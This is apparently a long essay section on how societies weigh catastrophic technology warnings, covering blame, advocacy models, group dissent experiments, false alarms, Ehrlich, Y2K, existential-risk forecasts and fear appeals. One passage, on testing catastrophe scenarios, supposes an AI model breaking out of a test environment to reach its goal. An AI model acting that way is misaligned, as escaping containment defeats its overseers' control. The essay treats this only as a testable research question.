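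Another study separated the fear of being wrong from the size of the danger. Some of its 539 participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were almost the same. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of their monthly income to warn anonymously when the storm was unlikely. Caviola and his co-authors found a similar pattern among 498 local politicians, who had a stronger preference for anonymity when a risk was severe but unlikely than when it was milder but likely. The 500 AI researchers they surveyed were also more worried about being criticised for warning of an unlikely, major risk from AI than of a likely, smaller one.

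The warnings were hypothetical, and the differences were modest. Most people have never had to decide whether to alarm a whole country, so they may not know what they would do. Still, their fear of blame seems reasonable. Caviola and colleagues also found that even judges and lawyers thought a warning less justified if the danger had not materialised, which is another example of outcome bias.

Raising an alarm also brings rewards, but not to everyone who does it. Newspapers repeated the estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk and ignored calmer forecasts. A campaign group whose donors share its fears may raise money from a frightening report and lose little if the danger never arrives, while an engineer who gives the same warning may lose the trust of colleagues. The critics the public hears may therefore be unrepresentative of the people who know about a danger.

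Suppose nine experts each think that a technology has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a tenth thinks the chance is 11%. The average is 2%. If only the tenth expert is worried enough to speak, the public hears 11%, and if that expert keeps quiet, it hears no estimate at all. Either way, people get a poor idea of what the ten experts think. An anonymous survey would do better, as long as the less worried experts answer it.

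The first warning is the hardest to give. Participants were much more willing to warn if someone else already had, because others would then share any blame. A few very worried people can therefore prompt less worried people to come forward, one after another. This resembles the cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described, but here the later speakers already had their own concerns and had been hiding them. Outsiders find it difficult to tell such people from those who are merely following the crowd.

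Critics can partly protect themselves by giving a probability. When a danger did not materialise, participants trusted a critic more and blamed them less if the critic had originally said how likely it was. A critic who says "there is a 5% chance" may get less attention than one who says "this will kill us", but will find it easier to explain the warning if the disaster doesn't happen.

### When partisans reveal the truth

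Biased sources can still give a government accurate information. Suppose every company has a certificate rating its product's safety from 0 to 10, which it can hide but not forge. A company with a 10 will show its certificate. The government then knows that any company hiding its certificate has at most a 9, so companies with a 9 will want to show theirs too, and so on down the scale. In the end only companies with a 0 have no reason to show their certificates, so the government can infer that any company hiding one has a 0.

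Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analysed such situations in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* and found that a decision-maker may not need opposed advocates if she understands the issue, knows what each party wants and draws the right conclusion when a party withholds information. In the example with the certificates, a critic adds nothing because the regulator's scepticism has already made the companies reveal everything.

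Many decision-makers are less sceptical and believe what they are shown without asking what is missing. Opposed advocates can help them. The critic who reported only the three studies out of ten that found harm would mislead a naive listener, but the technology's builder has good reason to mention the other seven. Once both have spoken, the listener knows about all ten without having to suspect anyone. According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition can replace scepticism in this way if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Otherwise, a decision-maker may need both, and competition is generally not enough if she is naive or poorly informed.

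Builders and critics are less opposed than they look. The company behind the headset that supposedly reads workers' minds wants people to think it works, and a critic who warns about mind-reading employers has the same interest. Neither has a reason to publicise a test in which the headset failed. A government that listened only to these two would learn a lot about whether mind-reading is desirable but nothing about whether the headset can do it. It would also need to hear from someone who doubts both, such as the computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology.

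One side may also be unable to produce the evidence it needs. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica showed in 2017 that competition does not always increase the information people receive. It can be relied on to do so, whatever the parties want, only if each party could by itself supply any evidence more informative than what they jointly provide. A critic who wants to run a more revealing test on an AI model but has no access to it does not meet this condition.

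*Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which one or two senders chose how much to reveal to a receiver. Two senders revealed more in total than one did, and the receiver earned more as a result. But competition helped less than theory predicts, because the two senders still held some information back.

### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral

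The advocates discussed so far already had their evidence. In practice somebody has to look for it, which takes time and money. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in their 1999 paper *Advocates* that two partisans may look harder than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that the argument starts from how much more easily outsiders can see a government's decision than judge the quality of the information behind it. Investigators' rewards therefore tend to depend on the decision.

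Suppose a minister can promote a technology, restrict it or leave policy unchanged. She will promote it if she sees evidence of large benefits but none of serious danger, and restrict it in the opposite case. If she sees both kinds of evidence or neither, she will leave policy unchanged. Searching for each kind costs $10,000 and has a 60% chance of success. She hires one neutral investigator and pays a fee only if the findings lead her to change policy, because an investigator who could be paid without a change might not search.

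| What the investigator looks for | Chance of earning the fee | Cost of searching |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0% | $0 |
| **Danger only** | 60% | $10,000 |
| **Danger and benefits** | 48% | $20,000 |

The second search costs another $10,000 and makes the fee less likely. An investigator who does both searches has a 48% chance of earning the fee, made up of a 24% chance of finding only danger and a 24% chance of finding only benefits. There is also a 36% chance of finding both, in which case the findings cancel out and the minister does nothing. Raising the fee makes the second search even less attractive. Whenever each search has more than a 50% chance of success, no payment that depends only on the decision will persuade one investigator to do both.

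Now suppose the minister hires a critic, who earns a fee only if she restricts the technology, and an advocate for the builders, who earns one only if she promotes it. The critic earns the fee by finding danger when the advocate finds no benefits, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. A fee of about $41,700 is just enough to make searching worthwhile for the critic, and the same fee is just enough for the advocate. The minister therefore gets both searches and pays $20,000 on average, which is what they cost.

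If evidence is harder to find, the decision-maker can get a neutral investigator to do both searches, but she has to overpay. When each search has a 30% chance of success, she pays an average of $35,000 for $20,000 of work. Two advocates would still do that work for $20,000.

The result depends heavily on how the minister pays people. A salaried scientist earns the same whatever the minister decides, and may gain colleagues' respect by publishing evidence on both sides. The staff of the Office of Technology Assessment were in roughly this position. The argument applies better to consultants, journalists and campaigners, who need their work to make a visible difference. For them, showing that both sides have strong points can take a lot of effort for little reward.

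Advocates can also hide evidence. A critic who tests whether engineered mosquitoes harm bees may find that they don't, and then say nothing. If the developers never ran that test, the minister won't hear the reassuring result, and may restrict or block the mosquitoes' release when she should have allowed it. A neutral investigator would have less reason to hide the result. Partisans may therefore find more evidence than a neutral investigator but report a smaller share of it.

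Beniers and colleagues add that the order of the searches matters. If the builders find strong evidence of benefits early on, the critic can at most persuade the minister to do nothing, so a critic paid only for restrictions will give up. The minister could also pay a fee when things stay as they are, but then she would sometimes pay advocates who had found nothing. It is cheaper for her to let the builders search first and then offer the critic a fee that depends on what they found. Many European governments prepare budgets in this order, with spending ministries arguing for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

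A regulator could do something similar by asking a company to explain why its product is safe and then paying outsiders to find mistakes in the explanation. Two searches in a row take longer than two at the same time, which may be a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months.

### Can anyone check a catastrophe?

These models usually assume that people can hide evidence but cannot invent it. If people can exaggerate with little consequence, builders can call a technology safe and critics can call it deadly regardless of the truth. A government then learns nothing from listening to both, just as it learned nothing from the critic in the first section who warned about everything.

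Catastrophic scenarios only partly meet this assumption. Nobody can directly check a claim that AI will end civilisation, but the scenario usually contains smaller claims that researchers can test, for example that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or that it will break out of a test environment to reach its goal. The last steps, such as whether governments would contain an attack once it began, are much harder to test. Two advocates can therefore tell a government a lot about the early steps of a scenario and still leave it almost as unsure about the end as before.

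Joy's warning about self-copying machines was harder to check. No such machine existed, so critics could not test one, and builders could not show that future versions would be safe. Both sides had to rely on arguments about physics. Other physicists can check such arguments only if they are willing to spend the time, and the government must still work out which physicists are right.

The second assumption is that both sides can afford to search. Large AI companies have tens of billions of dollars in revenue, direct access to their own models, and records of how people use them. Most critics have far less money and see only what the companies release. In the minister's example, a critic who cannot afford the $10,000 search will bring no evidence of danger, so the minister will promote the technology whenever the builders find benefits, and she may think she has heard from both sides.

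Scepticism about silence can make up for some of this imbalance, but only if people know that the company has information to withhold. Suppose that 10% of products are dangerous and that half of all companies run a test that would reveal the danger. Companies with good results publish them. The others say nothing, because they either got bad results or never ran the test. Out of 100 products, 45 are safe and have published results. The remaining 55 include all 10 dangerous ones, so a company's silence raises the probability of danger from 10% to only about 18%. If every company had to run the test, only those with dangerous products would stay silent. When testing is optional, a company that suspects a bad result can protect itself by not running the test.

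A law that required companies to run such tests and say they had done so would therefore make a sceptical regulator much more effective, even without critics. Critics would still be useful for suggesting which tests to require, since a builder has little reason to think of new ways its product could fail.

### What happens when groups disagree

The economists studied advocates who try to persuade someone else, but decision-makers also disagree among themselves. Psychologists have studied this with puzzles called hidden profiles, in which each member of a group knows different facts and the group can find the best answer only by sharing them. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did so when the important facts were divided among them. Members mostly talked about what they all already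 knew.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps groups make better decisions. They asked groups of three students to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student read only part of this information, which showed the best candidate with three good points and three bad, and each of the others with four good and two bad.

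The students stated their preferences before meeting, and the researchers used these to put the groups together. Each group then had to agree on one candidate. The results from 135 groups were as follows:

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| **All three preferred the same wrong candidate** | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| **They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate** | 12 of 46 (26%) |
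| **They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate** | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| **Everyone had all the information** | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups did best when they included a dissenter who was right, but they also did better than like-minded groups when their members preferred different wrong candidates. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in like-minded groups. Members of one like-minded group mentioned no facts and ended the discussion once they found that they preferred the same candidate.

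This is the best evidence in this section that a mistaken critic can improve a decision. But the difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant, and the 1985 experiment found no such benefit. There, 12% of the groups with conflicting information chose the best option, compared with 24% of those without. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the 1985 method was poor at producing real disagreement. This is plausible, because it varied what people read but could not guarantee what they would prefer.

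The experiment's design also favoured dissenters. Except in the groups that had all the information, most or all members initially preferred the wrong candidate, so almost any disagreement could do some good. No group started out agreeing on the right candidate and then faced a dissenter who was wrong. A critic of a sound consensus might waste the group's time or talk its members out of the correct view. The results suggest that governments benefit from critics when the prevailing opinion is mistaken, but governments don't know in advance when it is mistaken.

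### Sincere critics and assigned ones

Organisations that lack a dissenter sometimes appoint one. A devil's advocate must attack the group's plan, whatever he or she thinks of it. In dialectical inquiry, a related technique, somebody argues for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Charles Schwenk reviewed the experiments on both in a 1990 meta-analysis, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite as evidence that such techniques improve groups' decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise say that earlier research found both to be better than relying on unchallenged expert advice. However, the techniques also give a meeting more structure, so the improvement may not come entirely from the disagreement.

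A sincere critic seems to work better than an appointed one. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who faced a sincere minority with people who faced three kinds of devil's advocate. Some advocates held the view they argued for, some held the opposite view, and some kept their own view to themselves. The sincere minority led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mostly led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

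Surprisingly, devil's advocates did worse even when they agreed with what they were saying. Perhaps people find it easier to dismiss an objection if someone had to make it. Harari may have a mild form of this problem, since some readers who know he chose to concentrate on the dangers may conclude that he is only doing his job.

A devil's advocate may still be useful to people who already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied escalation, which means continuing with a failing course of action or putting more into it. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. They became less prone to escalation when their members had started with different preferences and one member also played devil's advocate. This matters for Collingridge's worry about entrenchment, because a government that has spent heavily on a technology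 may be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake.

Most of these participants were probably students, but *Productive conflict in group decision making*, by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers. It tested sincere and assigned dissent as remedies for groups' habit of looking for information that supports the option they already favour. The researchers later cited that work as evidence that a dissenting minority makes people more open to information that goes against their own preferences.

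### From the laboratory to public debate

Disagreement has much worse results among companies' top managers. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on top managers' disagreements about strategy. They found that these disagreements damaged relationships, made managers worse at sharing and combining information, and harmed their organisations. Some of the causation may run the other way, since managers of a failing company have more to disagree about, but the findings don't support the idea that disagreement among top managers is usually good for a firm.

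The difference may come from what the participants wanted. The students choosing a pilot shared a goal, because all three could win a music voucher if the group chose correctly. Managers often compete for budgets and promotions. Toma and Butera point out in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that members of real groups often have such competitive incentives. Someone who expects to lose a budget if a fact becomes known has a good reason not to mention that fact.

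Builders and critics are usually more like the managers. A company that reveals a weakness may lose sales, and a campaigner who admits that a danger is small may lose donors. Unlike both groups, builders and critics do not have to agree on anything. The students had to decide unanimously, so two of them could not simply ignore the third. In public debate, each side can talk to its own supporters and leave the other side's best points unanswered. Prolonged discussion does not necessarily bring people together either, as forecasters who debated existential risk barely changed their minds.

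The students also knew there was a correct answer and that some of them had facts the others lacked. People arguing about whether AI could cause human extinction disagree at least as much about how to interpret the same facts as about which facts are true. Sharing information does less to settle disagreements about interpretation. Stirling would say that some of them cannot be settled at all, because people value the possible outcomes differently.

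The experiments are a better guide to small bodies that must decide jointly, such as a regulator's advisory panel or a company's safety board. They suggest including at least one sincere critic, giving that person the same information as everyone else, and choosing members who would rather get the answer right than win. For a wider debate, a regulator could imitate the students' rule by refusing to approve a technology until its builder had replied in writing to the critics' main objections. The regulator would have to limit the number of objections, or critics could delay a harmless product indefinitely.

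## How often have catastrophic warnings proved right?

If a regulator decides which critics to listen to by counting how many past warnings came true, the result depends heavily on who compiled the list. Opponents of regulation have filled books with scares that came to nothing. The European Environment Agency, which favours precaution, published a volume of case studies in 2001, all of dangers that somebody had noticed early and governments had failed to prevent.

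Even a complete list of warnings would be hard to score. A predicted catastrophe may not happen because people acted on the warning. The warning may also have given only a probability, which is hardly contradicted if the catastrophe doesn't happen. A series of catastrophes that don't happen is much stronger evidence against a critic who gave high probabilities than against one who gave low ones. If 20 unrelated dangers each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 36% chance that none of them will. If each has a 30% chance, the chance that none will happen is less than one in a thousand.

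The share of warnings that were false also doesn't show whether critics are worth hearing, since about 96% of the warnings from the useful critic in the first section were false alarms. To measure how well critics tell dangerous products from safe ones, somebody would also have to count the safe products that nobody warned about, and hardly anyone keeps such a list.

### 88 alleged false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of case studies (2013), is the largest attempt to count false alarms. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, many of them in a few sceptical books, including one by Wildavsky. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken compulsory measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or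 more, that the risk was not real. For that evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, then on journals.

Only four of the 88 cases passed:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Real risk** | 28 | Acid rain |
| **Evidence uncertain or disputed** | 32 | Mobile phones |
| **No regulation followed** | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
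| **Accusers looked at only part of the risk** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **Reducing one risk could increase another** | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| **False alarm** | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

By this count, nearly a third of the supposed false alarms concerned real dangers, so people who accuse critics of crying wolf are often wrong too. But Hansen and Tickner were counting mistaken regulations, so their figure of four understates the number of mistaken warnings. For example, large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the scare led some British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it isn't counted as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine.

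If only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms count as settled, about 13% of the warnings in settled cases were false. If all 11 unregulated cases are also counted as false alarms, the figure rises to 35%. That is probably too high, because one of those cases was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

The 32 undecided cases could change the result much more. Scientists find it very hard to show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A harmless product can therefore stay in the undecided row for decades.

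The verdicts also depend on who gives them. Hansen and Tickner classified Love Canal as a real risk, while Kuran and Sunstein used it as their main example of a scare. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". *More or less precaution?*, another chapter in the same European Environment Agency volume, blames opposition to precaution on vested interests and on scientists who don't acknowledge their own ignorance. Readers have some reason to suspect that such a volume would be lenient towards critics. That suspicion applies less to the list of cases, which came mostly from the other side of the debate.

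A bigger limitation is that most of the cases concern chemicals, food or pollution, where researchers can study people who have already been exposed. Hardly any could have threatened a whole society. Of the four false alarms (swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease), swine flu came closest to doing so. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a US army base fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the virus never returned.

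The flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion. A vaccine that could prevent a loss of that size was worth buying if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2%. Every previous new strain of flu had led to a major epidemic, so the experts had good reason to think the chance was higher than that. However, the vaccine seems to have given a small number of people a rare nerve disease, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, but they never properly debated the idea at the meeting.

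### The famine that didn't come

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich made a catastrophic forecast that is unusually easy to check. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve to death in each year of the 1970s. In the first edition, he expected famines to kill hundreds of millions that decade. He extended the period to include the 1980s in the revised edition of 1971.

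Ehrlich's minimum comes to 100 million deaths in ten years. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines killed fewer than 9 million people between 1970 and 2022. The foundation counts only famines with more than 100,000 deaths, and hunger also kills many people outside famines. Ehrlich also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, but it fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 per 1,000 in 2023. These rates come from a hostile obituary, Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), which adds that farmers now produce over a third more calories per person than in the 1960s.

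Ehrlich's warning does not seem to have prevented the famine he predicted. He ruled out that possibility in advance, predicting that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever crash programmes people began. He accepted that growing more food could save many lives, but called this only a "stay of execution" without population control. Plant breeders had developed high-yielding wheat before his book came out, so the book can't have prompted that work. China's one-child policy began only around 1980, too late to have prevented a famine in the 1970s.

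A more sympathetic obituary, Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings*, calls Ehrlich's predictions overstated but plausible at the time. Famine was a real danger in 1968. About 130 million people had died in famines over the previous hundred years, some 30 million of them in China only a few years earlier. That record would have justified a warning that mass famine was possible, and perhaps large spending on agriculture, but not telling readers that the battle to feed humanity was already lost.

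### A bet on five metals

Ehrlich's opponents often cite a bet he lost to the economist Julian Simon, who thought people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 Ehrlich chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If their inflation-adjusted price rose over the next ten years, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

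Simon may have been lucky in the decade his bet covered. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) replayed the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. According to Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon would have won eight of the ten bets that started in the 1980s but only four of those that started in the 1990s. The 99 periods overlap, however, so they amount to far fewer than 99 independent tests. The sharp rise in metal prices after 2000, for example, helped Ehrlich in many of them.

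The winner also depends on what "more expensive" means. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, whose writers side with Simon, measures prices by how many hours a manual worker must work to buy the metals. On that measure, Simon wins 54.2% of the periods from 1900 to 2019, and the cost of the metals fell by 87% between those years. Both calculations can be right, because wages rose much faster than other prices. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices show only how scarce one resource is compared with others, so the bet could not show whether resources in general were running out.

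Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon another bet on different indicators, but he refused. *Care to Wager Again?* finds that the measurable indicators would have favoured Ehrlich's side over the first ten years, though the results shift towards Simon over a longer period. The bets are therefore weak evidence of whether Ehrlich was a good forecaster. His famine prediction is much better evidence, because it was specific and he allowed almost no chance that it was wrong.

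### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Predicted consequences ranged from severe economic damage to the end of civilisation. When 1 January 2000 passed with little disruption, the people who had organised the repairs said their work had prevented a disaster, while sceptics said the danger had always been small.

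Both explanations predict few failures in well-prepared countries. They differ about countries that did little, which should have suffered badly if the repairs prevented disaster. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) makes this comparison. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated.

English-speaking countries made the greatest effort to prepare for the Y2K bug, and Australia alone spent an estimated A$12 billion. Italy's official coordinating body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe and poorer countries did almost nothing. The US and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet none of these countries had serious failures, and neither did the many small American businesses that had not prepared.

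A US government council offered several explanations in 2000, including that the unprepared countries relied less on computers. Quiggin replies that this may be true of very poor countries but is absurd for Italy, and that countries with older computers should have had more trouble. The council also thought small firms had fixed their problems without reporting them. Over 70% of companies in surveys had some date-related fault before the date change, and the public heard about almost none of these faults. Quiggin takes this as evidence that most organisations could have waited and repaired faults as they appeared.

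Another explanation was that unprepared countries benefited from American work. Quiggin finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that engineers had to check huge numbers of devices one by one. He seems to dismiss this explanation too quickly, because a software company that corrected its program could send the new version to customers everywhere. Work paid for in the United States may therefore have prevented some failures in Italy.

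The comparison is still strong evidence that the predictions of collapse were wrong and that much of the spending was unnecessary. It isn't evidence against repairing the most important systems, which Italy also did and Quiggin supports. The warning probably led to repairs that prevented serious failures in a few places, and was a false alarm in most others.

People could have learned much of this in time. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting software had to handle the new date early. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. But nobody reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000 either. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* describes official advice in Australia that the greatest immediate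 threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

Quiggin thinks managers overspent because they feared blame. A manager who recommended waiting would save the company money if nothing broke, but might face a lawsuit if something did. One who recommended checking everything could always say afterwards that the checks had worked. Caviola and colleagues found that fear of blame discourages people from giving a warning. Once a warning is widely known, the same fear can discourage people from questioning it.

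*A precautionary tale* (2002) points out that the Y2K spending wasn't all wasted, because it also left organisations with better computer systems. Nobody knows how much those improvements were worth. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin complains that researchers have published almost no serious evaluations and that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

A test like this needs some people to ignore the warning and face the consequences separately from those who heed it. It wouldn't work for the ozone layer, which protects every country whether or not that country has acted.

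### Were the most worried forecasters less accurate?

Because it is hard to settle whether old warnings were right, some researchers collect forecasts in advance and score them later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for about two decades with 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, from "foxes", who combine many ideas and qualify them. The hedgehogs were more confident but less accurate, especially about the distant future. Some hedgehogs expected booms and others expected collapse, so the finding is a reason to distrust confident optimists as well as confident pessimists. Tetlock also found that experts the media sought out more often tended to be more overconfident, which suggests that the public hears too much from hedgehogs.

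Tetlock later helped to run a tournament about the end of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* describes how it brought together specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war with "superforecasters", who had predicted short-term events unusually well. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

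| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe from any cause** | 9% | 20% |
| **Extinction from any cause** | 1% | 6% |
| **Catastrophe from AI** | 2.1% | 12% |
| **Extinction from AI** | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. The institute later tried again with a smaller group, in which worried experts gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and sceptics gave it 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their forecasts closer together. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

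Waiting until 2100 won't settle the argument either. Suppose someone thinks the superforecasters and the experts are equally likely to be right about the risk of extinction from AI. If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, this person should put the chance that the superforecasters were right at just under 51%.

The organisers therefore checked the nearer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. People who feared long-term catastrophe more were about as accurate as the others, with every correlation between fear and accuracy close to zero. On average, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that current trends would continue.

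The two groups made different mistakes, however. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6%, and AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 60 times the amount captured in 2024, while the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts may have expected all technology to move faster, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

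AI has kept advancing quickly since that check, and by late 2026 agents were often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In one forecast that is still unresolved, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The 1% now looks much too low, and the 9% probably does too.

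Someone who trusted the experts and the superforecasters equally in 2022 might have averaged their forecasts for extinction from AI and got about 1.7%. The four AI results were roughly two and a half times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Treating those results as a single piece of evidence, because they mostly reflect one trend, raises the weight on the experts from 50% to about 72% and the estimate of extinction to about 2.3%. Even that small increase is justified only if people who are better at predicting what AI can do are also better at predicting whether it will kill everyone, and the tournament has produced no evidence that they are.

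## Do catastrophic warnings change what the public thinks and does?

Critics who write books or sign open letters usually hope that worried voters will press governments to act. But people may hear a warning without worrying, worry about it less than about rent or war, or care a great deal and still do nothing. Researchers have mostly studied what people think and intend after a warning, and have much less evidence about what people then do.

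### How well fear persuades

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 groups totalling 27,372 people. In each experiment, some people received a frightening message and others a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved people towards the recommended view or action by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which means a typical person who received one was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

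Some kinds of message worked better than others:

| The message | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| **Said that the recommended action works, or that people can do it** | 0.43 |
| **Gave no such assurance** | 0.21 |
| **Asked for a single action, such as a vaccination** | 0.43 |
| **Asked for repeated action, such as regular exercise** | 0.21 |
| **Stressed how bad the harm was and that it could happen to the reader** | 0.39 |
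| **Stressed only how bad the harm was** | 0.23 |

The last two rows matter for warnings about unlikely disasters, because a critic can truthfully say that human extinction would be terrible but may not be able to truthfully say that it will probably happen to the reader. Messages that stressed only the severity of a harm improved people's attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

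Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals generally backfired. They found no benefit from making a moderately frightening message more frightening, but that comparison used only 21 groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The assurance in the first row could mean that the recommended action works or that people are capable of taking it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated the two in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. Messages that said the action works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not mention whether it works. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference. Few experiments had varied the two assurances separately, so this result comes mainly from comparing different studies. Still, it fits Dupuy's remark that communities tend to recognise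 a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. A critic who describes an AI disaster and a law that would make it less likely will probably persuade more people than one who describes only the disaster.

Most of this research is about health, where the person who acts gets the benefit. A tetanus vaccination protects the person who gets it, but a letter to a legislator about AI achieves little unless many other people write too. That may be why fear appeals about the environment seem weaker. Bigsby and Albarracín put the average effect of these appeals at 0.06, while Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for environmental and social topics. The second figure includes changes in attitudes as well as in intentions and behaviour, which may explain some of the gap. Both figures are based on fewer than 15 comparisons.

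Even in health, researchers seldom check what people go on to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one article recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people who saw a flipchart about tetanus with a fear appeal were as likely to get vaccinated as people who saw one without it.

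Frightening messages can persuade people even when they are false. In a 1974 experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, frightening messages about marijuana barely changed people's intentions, while those about a drug that did not exist changed them by 1.66 standard deviations, one of the largest effects in the collection. People already had opinions about marijuana, but they knew only what the researchers told them about the invented drug. Fear may therefore be most persuasive about new technologies, which the public is least able to judge.

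### Sharing bad news and planting trees

A larger experiment compared people's willingness to share information about climate change with their willingness to do tedious work to have trees planted. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, reports that the researchers collected them in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. The researchers also measured belief in climate change and support for policies against it. The work was a number-checking task, and the researchers had real trees planted for people who kept at it.

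One of the 11 interventions was a gloomy message about the consequences of climate change, designed to provoke negative emotions. It increased willingness to share information by about 12%, more than any other intervention, but people who read it did less of the tree-planting task than the control group. None of the interventions increased tree planting. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* that several reduced it, and that some interventions that worked best for one outcome backfired on another.

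It is unclear why the gloomy message reduced people's effort. It may have made planting a few trees seem pointless, or put people in a bad mood for a boring task. Sinclair and colleagues report that about 85% of people worldwide already believe climate change is happening, so disbelief was not the main obstacle.

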